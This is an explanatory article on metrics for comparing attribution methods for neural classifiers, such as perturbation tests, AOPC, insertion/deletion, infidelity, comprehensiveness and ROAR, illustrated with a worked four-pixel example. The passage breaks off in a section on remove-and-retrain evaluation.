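# Metrics for Comparing Attribution Methods: Perturbation Scores, Map Entropy and Similarity Between Methods

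## What is an attribution map, and why are numbers needed to compare methods?

An attribution method takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and gives each part of the input a number for its importance to that prediction. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels. The numbers, arranged in the shape of the input, form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. Engineers use these maps to debug models. For example, if a network labels a photograph "greyhound", a map might show whether the label depends on the dog or on the furniture behind it. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that two methods applied to the same prediction often agree only in broad outline. Anyone using a map therefore has to decide which method to trust.

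Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a model that takes N input features and has one output per class. For one chosen output, usually the score of the correct class, an attribution method must return N numbers, each the contribution of one feature to that score. The number is positive if the feature raises the score and negative if it lowers it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add a baseline to the definition, which is an input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image. People assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause, so a feature's contribution is undefined until someone specifies what its absence means.

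An attribution map is a claim about the model, not about the world. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a claim that the model's decision relied more on some parts of the input than on the rest. For example, a bright spot over the left lung in a map of a chest X-ray means that the classifier's score depended on those pixels, not that the lung is diseased. The claim is false if the score didn't depend on them.

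"Depended" can mean more than one thing, though. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, for someone who has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar should go into the second investment, because it would return $10 there and only $1.05 in the first. But the first investment accounts for most of the $115,000 total, contributing $105,000 against $10,000 from the second. The two rankings are opposite, and both are correct. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution local if it measures how the output responds to a small change in an input, and global if it measures how much the input contributes to the output.

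### How the main methods compute a map

The **gradient** method is among the earliest. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated the class score near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. They then ranked pixels by the size of those derivatives, which takes only one backward pass through the network to compute. However, the method can miss an important input, because a function can be flat at that input's current value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero and x gets no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

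**Gradient times input** multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. For a linear model, this gives each feature's exact contribution relative to a baseline of zero, as in the second answer about the investments.

**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

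**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added, because a neural network's gradients fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the usual settings as about 50 copies with noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's share of the score among that neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions on the forward pass, so the total stays the same apart from the effect of small stabilising terms. Ancona and colleagues prove that the common ε-version of LRP is identical to gradient times input whenever the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

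**Grad-CAM** traces the class score back only to the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids ("feature maps"), each recording where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the image's size. The resulting maps are smooth and coarse.

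**Occlusion** covers part of the image, runs the model again, and records how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The map depends a good deal on the size of the patch. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, it focuses on the main subject only with the larger patches. They also define a version that sets one feature at a time to zero.

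**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is how much the model's output rises when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added one by one to an empty input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive division of a prediction that meets three conditions: the parts sum to the prediction, absent features get nothing, and a feature's share never shrinks when its contribution grows. The number of model runs needed for exact computation doubles with every added feature, so practical versions use sampling or shortcuts.

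### The four-pixel example

A model with four pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Let

f = 0.6 max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 x₃,

with every pixel equal to 1 and a removed pixel set to 0. Pixel 4 has no effect on f. The output is 1 for the full image and 0 for the empty one. Pixels 1 and 2 are spares for each other: either one alone keeps the maximum at 1.

A pixel's *Shapley value* is the average amount it adds to the output over all 24 orders in which the four pixels can be added. In 12 of these orders, pixel 1 comes before pixel 2, raises the maximum from 0 to 1 and adds 0.6 to the output. In the other 12, pixel 2 has already raised the maximum, so pixel 1 adds nothing. Pixel 1's average is therefore 0.3, and by symmetry so is pixel 2's. Pixel 3 always adds 0.4 and pixel 4 always adds nothing, so their values are 0.4 and 0.

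In one-at-a-time occlusion, removing pixel 1 doesn't change the output, because pixel 2 keeps the maximum at 1. Removing pixel 2 doesn't change it either, because pixel 1 does the same. Removing pixel 3 lowers the output by 0.4, and removing pixel 4 has no effect.

*Gradient times input.* The maximum has no single derivative when x₁ and x₂ are tied, so software has to choose one. If x₁ rises slightly, f grows at a rate of 0.6, but if x₁ falls slightly, f doesn't change, because x₂ is then the maximum. Simonyan and colleagues give a rule for the max-pooling layers of image networks, in which the whole gradient goes to the input that supplied the maximum. Under this rule, a program that takes the first of two tied values gives a gradient of 0.6 for pixel 1, 0 for pixel 2 and 0.4 for pixel 3. Multiplying by the input leaves these values unchanged because every input is 1.

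| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| One-at-a-time occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gradient times input | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

A program that broke the tie the other way would swap the gradient values for pixels 1 and 2, and one that split the gradient evenly would reproduce the Shapley map. Integrated gradients also depends on how the program breaks the tie, because x₁ equals x₂ at every point on the straight line from the empty image to the full one.

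Each map is correct, but they measure different things. The Shapley map shows how much each pixel adds on average when pixels are added in random order. The occlusion map shows how much the model's output drops when one pixel is removed and the rest stay. The gradient map shows which pixels' values were carried through to the output on this run, and with what weight. The three numbers for pixel 1 are related. The most it can add in any order is 0.6, the least is 0, and the average is 0.3.

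The example also shows why no map could predict the effect of every possible removal by adding up its values. Removing pixel 1 alone doesn't change the output, so its value must be 0, and the same is true of pixel 2. But removing both lowers the output by 0.6, while their values add up to 0, because one number per feature can't represent the interaction between them. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they study, including occlusion and integrated gradients, the sums are correct for every set of features only if the model behaves linearly.

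Which answer seems most natural can be partly subjective. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online participants a small decision tree for disease risk, with fever and cough as its inputs, and asked them to divide the credit. The most popular answer was the equal split that Shapley values give, though some participants gave more to one symptom. This is a fairly small amount of evidence about how people like to share credit, and it does not bear on which map describes a model best.

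The same method can also give different attributions when the baseline changes. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns one half to each feature if the baseline is (0, 0), but assigns the full attribution to x₂ if the baseline is (1, 0), because only x₂ differs from that baseline.

### Why looking at the maps does not settle it

With real networks, nobody knows the true importance of each input, so the natural fallback is to look at the maps and pick the one that seems sensible. Molnar's chapter gives an example of such a comparison. He ran three methods on the image network VGG-16, using several pictures, including one of a dog beside a book. The network labelled that picture "greyhound" with a probability of 35 percent. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the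 book.

Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may really have used the book, in which case the implausible map is valuable because it exposes a fault in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues' central complaint about evaluation is that an error of the model and an error of the method look the same to an observer. They also give a milder example, in which integrated gradients marks pixels on the leaf in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly. A network may reasonably use the leaf as a clue. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that researchers should not deliberately avoid implausible explanations, since these may reveal an implausible mechanism.

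The opposite error is probably more common, because a map that looks right invites no further checking. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared several methods with an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes of brightness and uses no model at all. Its output looked strikingly like some of the attribution maps. They then took a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the maps as they went. With integrated gradients and gradient times input the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost everything they had learned. The signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, but a viewer who looks at brightness alone would not notice. Both methods multiply by the input, and so the picture shows through whatever the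 model does. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back, barely changed at all. (The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test.)

Jacovi and Goldberg object in principle to having people judge explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a correct explanation would not need one. Human-drawn labels of the "important" region do not help either, because they mark what the model *should* have used, and a good method must also explain wrong predictions.

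### Faithfulness, brevity and usefulness

The property being compared is faithfulness, which is how accurately a map represents the model's behaviour on the input it explains. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires an explanation to identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Which regions meet this requirement can still be disputed. In the four-pixel example, pixel 1 has no influence alone but a great deal together with pixel 2. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest no longer treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere, and instead measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

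*EvalAttAI* (2023) defines plausibility as how convincing a map is to a human viewer. Some metrics measure it by counting the important pixels that fall inside a human-drawn outline of the object.

Brevity, the concentration of a map on few features, is different from quality, though the two are easy to confuse because short explanations are pleasant to read. The occlusion map is the briefest of the three maps above, with all its weight on pixel 3, but it leaves out the pair that carries 0.6 of the output. Conversely, a faithful map of a model that averages a thousand pixels has to be spread out.

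An attribution map can also be useful to people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A faithful explanation can also be useless to people. Selvaraju and colleagues remark in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which for a deep network nobody could read. Confusing usefulness with faithfulness matters most when the stakes are high, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the reasons for it.

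Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test they trusted, so they judged attribution methods by their mathematical properties instead of judging the maps. This rules out some methods, but they acknowledge that integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy their chosen axioms, and the two can give different maps. Researchers therefore also use scores that they can compute without knowing the true importances. A perturbation test, which Samek and colleagues proposed for heatmaps in 2015, changes or removes the pixels that a map ranks highly and records what happens to the output, to test whether the output depends on those pixels. Entropy measures whether the map is concentrated on a few pixels, making the explanation brief, or spread over many. Inter-method similarity measures how closely the map matches those from other methods, in the hope that independent methods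 would not all go wrong in the same way.

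## How does a perturbation test score an attribution map?

A perturbation test scores a map by how fast the model's output falls as the tester destroys pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest. The tester only needs to change the input and read the output, without human labels or access to the inside of the model. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed a version for colour photographs. An earlier test flipped single pixels in images with only two pixel values.

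### From a map to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the image into small regions and use the map to rank them from most to least important.
2. Replace the pixels of the top-ranked region with random values. Keep that change, replace the next region as well, and carry on down the ranking for L steps.
3. After each step, run the model on the damaged image and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
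4. Subtract each recorded score from the score for the intact image, then average these drops over all the steps and over many images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = average over images of { 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] }

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, so the k = 0 term is always zero. AOPC is named for the area between a horizontal line at the starting score and the curve of the score against the number of regions replaced. This area is large when the curve falls steeply at the start. A drop at the first step also counts in every later term of the sum, while a drop at the last step counts only once, so the top of the ranking affects AOPC far more than the bottom.

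The Shapley map of the four-pixel example has the values 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0. The test removes pixel 3 first, which lowers the output from 1 to 0.6. Pixels 1 and 2 tie for second place. Removing either one leaves the output at 0.6, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. Removing the other then lowers the output to 0, and removing pixel 4 changes nothing. The drops from the original output, starting before any removal, are 0, 0.4, 0.4, 1 and 1. They add up to 2.8, so AOPC is 2.8/5 = 0.56. No other order of these four pixels scores higher.

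An AOPC value means little on its own, because any classifier's score falls as noise replaces more of the image, and some classifiers' scores fall faster than others. Samek and colleagues therefore also removed regions in random order and reported each method's AOPC relative to that baseline. In the four-pixel model, the average AOPC over all 24 removal orders is 0.40, and the Shapley map's AOPC is 0.16 higher.

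AOPC tests only a map's ranking of the features, that is, whether removing the top-ranked ones one after another lowers the output fastest. Two maps that rank the pixels in the same order get the same AOPC, even if one gives the top pixel nearly all the credit and the other spreads the credit almost evenly.

### The experiment of 2015

Samek and colleagues compared sensitivity maps, deconvolution and LRP. Sensitivity maps are plain gradient maps without the signs. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus developed, sends a signal backwards through the network and discards the negative parts on the way.

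Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. ILSVRC2012 mostly shows objects, while MIT Places and SUN397 show scenes. They used one network for the object images and another, which other researchers had trained on MIT Places, for both sets of scenes. Each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157 percent of the image. They replaced the first 100 regions, 15.7 percent of the image, with uniform random noise, and repeated the process 10 times to average out the randomness of the noise. Running two such configurations took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation, so they limited each dataset to 5,040 images.

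LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and its maps also made the smallest image files. Deconvolution came second and was clearly better than random order. The methods beat random order by much more on the object images than on the scenes. Samek and colleagues put this down to clutter, since a street or a kitchen contains evidence almost everywhere and a random region is therefore likely to contain some.

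The strangest result was that sensitivity maps scored worse on SUN397 than perturbing regions in random order. On MIT Places, with the same network, they scored clearly better than random order, at least over the first steps. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's training. The network learned from MIT Places images, which differ from those in SUN397, and a derivative describes the model's function only in the immediate neighbourhood of one image. If training never covered that neighbourhood, the function's slopes there may be close to arbitrary. LRP and deconvolution suffer less, on this account, because they describe what the whole image contributes rather than what a tiny change would do.

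Samek and colleagues also give a more general reason for the weakness of sensitivity maps. A gradient describes a change in one particular direction, while the test is meant to identify regions where any kind of change destroys the prediction. This could explain why sensitivity maps do badly overall, but not why they did worse on SUN397 than on MIT Places, because it applies equally to both. The explanation from training does fit that difference, but it remains a conjecture because Samek and colleagues deliberately left the networks unchanged and did not train one on SUN397 to see whether the effect would disappear.

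All five had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour their method, because it assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance and doesn't use LRP's rule for sharing out the score. That seems right but incomplete. Sensitivity maps scored worse partly because they are local attributions, which were not designed for a test that destroys whole regions.

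A smaller experiment tracked one network as it trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. AOPC and accuracy rose together. Samek and colleagues saw this as a possible way to judge a network without labelled images. The result also means that AOPC depends on the model as well as the attribution method, so comparing scores from two different networks doesn't show which map is more faithful.

### Reversing the order, and adding instead of removing

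Samek and colleagues call their order "most relevant first" (MoRF). The reverse is "least relevant first" (LeRF). Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* that a good map should make the output fall quickly under MoRF and slowly under LeRF. LeRF tests whether the model can do without the features at the bottom of the ranking.

Ancona and colleagues tried both orders on an image of a handwritten 0, setting pixels to zero one at a time, to compare one-at-a-time occlusion with integrated gradients. The pixels ranked highest by occlusion had the larger effect on the output at first, but integrated gradients was ahead after about 20 removals. A single area under the curve can hide such a crossing, and which method scores better may depend on how many pixels are removed. Removing pixels with negative attributions raised the output, as expected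 if those pixels were evidence against the class.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two related scores, deletion and insertion. It also introduced an attribution method that covers an image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the model's score for each masked image. The **deletion** score is the area under the curve of the class probability as the tester removes pixels in MoRF order, so a low score is good. Li and colleagues describe deletion and AOPC as essentially the same metric. For a single image, with the same replacements and equal weight on every step, the deletion score is the starting output minus AOPC, which for the Shapley map is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

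For **insertion**, the tester starts from an image with no useful content and adds the top-ranked pixels first. A high score is good because it means a few of these pixels were enough to restore the prediction without the rest. Deletion instead tests whether the prediction fails when the top-ranked pixels are removed.

Insertion is also closely related to LeRF. Removing the three lowest-ranked pixels of the four-pixel image leaves only the top-ranked pixel, which gives the same image as the first insertion step. If both tests use the same blank value and run to the end, the model receives the same images in opposite orders, so the average output is identical.

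The blank value can distort either score, so deletion and insertion often use different ones. Petsiuk and colleagues paint deleted pixels a constant grey but begin insertion from a blurred copy of the image. They point out that a classifier may classify an oval patch inserted on a plain canvas as a balloon. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

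Studies also differ in how many pixels they remove or add. Most use every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some stop after 3.6, 30 or 50 percent. Scores from tests with different stopping points are not comparable.

Deletion and insertion also favour maps of different shapes. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) measured both scores for its own attribution method, HSIC, at several levels of coarseness, using 1,000 ImageNet images and the network MobileNetV2. Sharper maps did better on deletion, and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper's explanation is that insertion starts from a black image, where secondary information helps the model a good deal, and a spread-out map adds more of that information early. It also argues that deletion is the better test because its early steps stay close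 to the image being explained. The argument is reasonable, but it favours the paper's own method, which led on deletion and lost to RISE on insertion.

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes a similar case for deletion. Its insertion results, on 2,000 ImageNet images, also show why the comparison should include a random baseline. On the first of four networks, RISE scored 0.546, the random baseline 0.233, gradient times input 0.194 and occlusion 0.154. Without the baseline, readers could mistake the two lowest scores for modest successes. Gradient times input and occlusion each scored below the baseline on three of the four networks.

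### Tests that use the values as well as the order

An attribution map gives magnitudes as well as a ranking. If pixel 3 has an attribution of 0.4 and pixel 1 has 0.2, the map can be read as a prediction that removing pixel 3 would lower the model's output twice as much as removing pixel 1. Several tests compare such predictions with the actual changes in output.

To compute the **single-pixel correlation**, the tester removes one pixel, records the drop in output, and restores the pixel before moving on to the next. The score is the Pearson correlation between the drops and the attributions, which is 1 when they are proportional. It tests whether each attribution reflects the effect of removing that pixel alone. One-at-a-time occlusion always scores 1 if it uses the same replacement value as the test, because its attributions are the drops themselves, so its perfect score is not evidence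 that it is a better method.

**Faithfulness correlation** extends the single-pixel test (the case n = 1) to groups of n features. For a fixed n, the tester draws groups at random, replaces each group with baseline values, and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the group's attributions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives this definition, which comes from Bhatt and colleagues.

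Ancona and colleagues had already used much the same calculation to measure a property called **Sensitivity-n**. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the attributions add up to the drop in output when that group is set to zero. One-at-a-time occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies. No method they study can satisfy it for every n unless the model behaves linearly, so they measured how close each one came. For each input and each n, from 1 to about 80 percent of the features, they drew 100 random groups and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the drops in output. They then averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset.

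Ancona and colleagues ran this test on handwritten digits, small colour images, ImageNet photographs and film reviews. In every experiment, occlusion's correlation was perfect at n = 1 and fell steadily as the groups grew. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients and related methods for effects that involve many features together. With a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods scored close to 1 for almost every n. They concluded that this network was behaving almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of the others, in which case the choice of method hardly matters.

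A correlation takes no account of scale. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves it unchanged, even though the predicted drops are now ten times too large. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, which they call **infidelity**:

Infidelity = average over I of [ I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

I is a change to the input, with one number per feature, which the tester draws from a chosen distribution. Φ is the list of attributions, and I·Φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results. That sum is the drop the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the drop that occurs. Low infidelity is good. The claim under test is that the attributions predict the *size* of the output's response to the chosen changes. (The attributions here are per unit of change, so a map that already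 includes multiplication by the input needs conversion first. In the four-pixel example every input is 1, and the two are the same.)

Everything depends on which changes the tester chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods are each optimal for some choice:

| Change to the input | Method with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A vanishingly small change to one feature | Gradient |
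| Removal of one whole feature | One-at-a-time occlusion |
| Removal of random groups, with the weights of Shapley's formula | Shapley values |
| Replacement of the whole input by the baseline | Any method that satisfies completeness |

In the four-pixel example, the choice of changes largely determines which map scores best. Removing one pixel at random gives an infidelity of 0 for the occlusion map, 0.045 for the Shapley map and 0.09 for gradient times input. When all four pixels are removed at once, the Shapley and gradient maps both score 0, because their values sum to 1, and the occlusion map scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The occlusion map goes from best to worst, although the model and the maps are the same.

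That is a weakness if the choice is arbitrary, but a strength if there is a reason for it. For example, Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels from a photograph is not very meaningful because the surrounding pixels still carry most of the information, so they suggest removing square patches instead.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

Explanations of text models often consist of a selection of words, called a rationale, without a number for each word. DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores for rationales in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which human annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. If R is the rationale and f is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text x, then:

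Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

To score an attribution map, the tester takes its highest-ranked words as the rationale. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction suffers when its words are removed, and, despite the metric's name, low sufficiency, because little is lost when only those words remain. DeYoung and colleagues average each score over rationales containing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words. Shanklin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness and AOPC both measure a drop in score and differ only in which inputs they compare. Sufficiency is similarly close to insertion.

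Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the selected words, and sufficiency tests whether those words are enough for it. Either can be true without the other. In the four-pixel model, keeping only pixels 1 and 3 leaves the output at 1, so the pair has a perfect sufficiency of 0. But its comprehensiveness is only 0.4, because pixel 2 makes up for the loss of pixel 1 when the pair is removed. Pixels 1 and 2 together have a higher comprehensiveness, 0.6, but a worse sufficiency, 0.4. A film review that calls the plot both "dull" and "tedious" could produce the same effect if either word alone were enough for a negative verdict.

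### Three winners on four pixels

The table gives the scores of all three maps. If a map gives several pixels the same value, the AOPC and insertion scores are averages over every way of breaking the tie. The insertion score is the mean output over the five images from empty to full.

| Map | AOPC | Insertion | Correlation, one pixel | Correlation, pairs | Correlation, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
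| Shapley values | **0.56** | 0.68 | 0.58 | **0.77** | **0.82** |
| One-at-a-time occlusion | 0.48 | 0.64 | **1.00** | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.42 | **0.72** | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Random order | 0.40 | 0.60 | – | – | – |

The Shapley map wins on AOPC, gradient times input wins on insertion, and occlusion wins on the single-pixel correlation.

The occlusion map ranks pixel 3 first, as the Shapley map does, but gives the other three pixels a value of zero, so their order is arbitrary. In a third of the possible orders, pixel 4 comes last and AOPC is 0.56. In the rest, removing pixel 4 wastes a step while the output is still 0.6, and AOPC is 0.44. The average is 0.48. Gradient times input ranks pixel 1 first. Removing it has no effect while pixel 2 remains, and wasting the first step lowers AOPC substantially. Pixel 3 follows, then pixels 2 and 4 in either order, which gives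 an AOPC of 0.48 or 0.36 and an average of 0.42, barely better than chance.

For insertion, the same first choice, pixel 1, is the best one. Adding it to an empty image raises the output to 0.6, and adding pixel 3 next raises it to 1. The outputs are 0, 0.6, 1, 1 and 1, and their mean of 0.72 is the highest any order can reach. The Shapley map starts with pixel 3, which raises the output to only 0.4, and reaches 1 at the next step. The occlusion map also starts with pixel 3 but may then add pixel 4, which doesn't raise the output.

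The reversal occurs because pixel 1's effect on the output depends on whether pixel 2 is present. A removal test starts with every pixel present, so removing pixel 1 first has no effect. An insertion test starts with every pixel absent, and adding pixel 1 first has a larger effect than adding any other pixel. The single-pixel correlation removes pixel 1 only while pixel 2 is present to compensate, so it counts any credit for pixel 1 as an error.

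The last two columns show that the occlusion map's perfect score falls as the groups grow. The map gives no credit to pixels 1 and 2 even when both are removed, so its correlation falls to 0.45 with pairs. With groups of three, the correlation is zero, meaning the sums have no linear relationship with the drops. Ancona and colleagues found a similar decline in real networks.

Redundant features like pixels 1 and 2 are common in photographs, where neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information. The disagreement also doesn't depend on the maximum function. Shanklin and colleagues construct another model with four features, in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different map as the most faithful. Adding a feature never lowers the score in their model, so features that count against the prediction don't cause the disagreement either.

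### The tests in work of 2025 and 2026

The older tests are still in use, now on more kinds of data. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, extended comprehensiveness and sufficiency from text to tables of medical data. Their new attribution method finds many altered versions of a patient's record and ranks each feature by how differently it is distributed between the versions that flip the model's prediction and those that don't. They compared it with established methods, including SHAP, a practical version of Shapley values, on diabetes and heart disease datasets. They claim their method is more faithful because it scored better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The two scores can disagree here too if features in the table overlap, as pixels 1 and 2 do.

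For their 2026 comparison, Shanklin and colleagues chose eight prominent criteria for their variety, so the list doesn't show which ones researchers use most. Six are described above: infidelity, faithfulness correlation, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, AOPC and insertion. The other two, the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features, come from Agarwal and colleagues. To measure the gap on important features, the tester adds random noise to the top-ranked features and averages the absolute change in the output, so rises and falls count equally. A large gap is good. For the gap on unimportant features, the tester adds noise to all the other features instead, and a small gap is good.

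These tests don't depend on the model's architecture, because they need only altered inputs and the resulting outputs. For a vision transformer, which reads an image as a grid of patches, a tester can remove patches. For a language model, a tester can remove words or parts of words. The tests check the same claims in both cases, and spare features cause the same problem.

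## When does removing pixels give a misleading score, and can it be repaired?

A perturbation test is fair only if the output falls because the model has lost evidence. In the four-pixel example that is always the reason, because the formula for f works equally well on any input. A trained network, however, learned from ordinary photographs. A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training, so the output may be erratic.

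In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) give examples of networks that changed their predictions when randomly chosen pixels were altered, even though most of the picture was still visible. In other examples, where the pixels were chosen using attribution maps, the new predictions included "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain". In all these cases, a drop in the score for the original class would count in the map's favour.

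Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained new networks of the same design on images damaged in the same way, and accuracy reached 63.53 percent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information a network needs to tell the classes apart, and most of the original drop in accuracy occurred because the damaged images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

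The damage matters more because it probably affects some maps' scores more than others, since the pattern of removed pixels differs from map to map. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad does well in ordinary removal tests because its top pixels are scattered across the whole image, and removing scattered pixels disrupts a network more than removing clustered ones.

### Retraining on the damaged images

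Hooker and colleagues turned their comparison into an evaluation procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a map for every image in the training and test sets, then replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. The share of pixels replaced is fixed in advance, from 10 to 90 percent of the image. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The score is the network's accuracy on the altered test images, averaged over five training runs. Lower accuracy indicates a better map, because it means the replaced pixels were needed for the task.

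They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information, and deliberately ranked the useless features first. Accuracy began to fall early when the model was not retrained, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the features were removed and only the useful ones remained.

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets of photographs. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, although it takes far more computation. Only two variants clearly beat the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

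One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the network that the maps explain. For example, a classifier might tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the wolf pictures, and a faithful map would mark the snow. If ROAR removes the snow and the retrained network learns to use the animals' faces instead, accuracy hardly changes, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

Hooker and colleagues accept that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy stays level, they say that either the pixels were useless to the model or other pixels carried the same information. In the four-pixel example, a network retrained without pixel 1 would rely on pixel 2. They recommend testing at many levels of removal and looking for the sudden drop in accuracy that occurs once every pixel carrying the same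 information has been removed. This helps when pixels are redundant, but not in the snow example, because the faces didn't duplicate anything the original classifier used.

### The shape of the hole

Retraining also creates a fault that the older tests didn't have. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* with a task in which a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the tester paints over the object. The painted patch is on the same side as the object was, so the retrained network can use the patch's position to get the answer. Accuracy stays high, so the good map scores badly.

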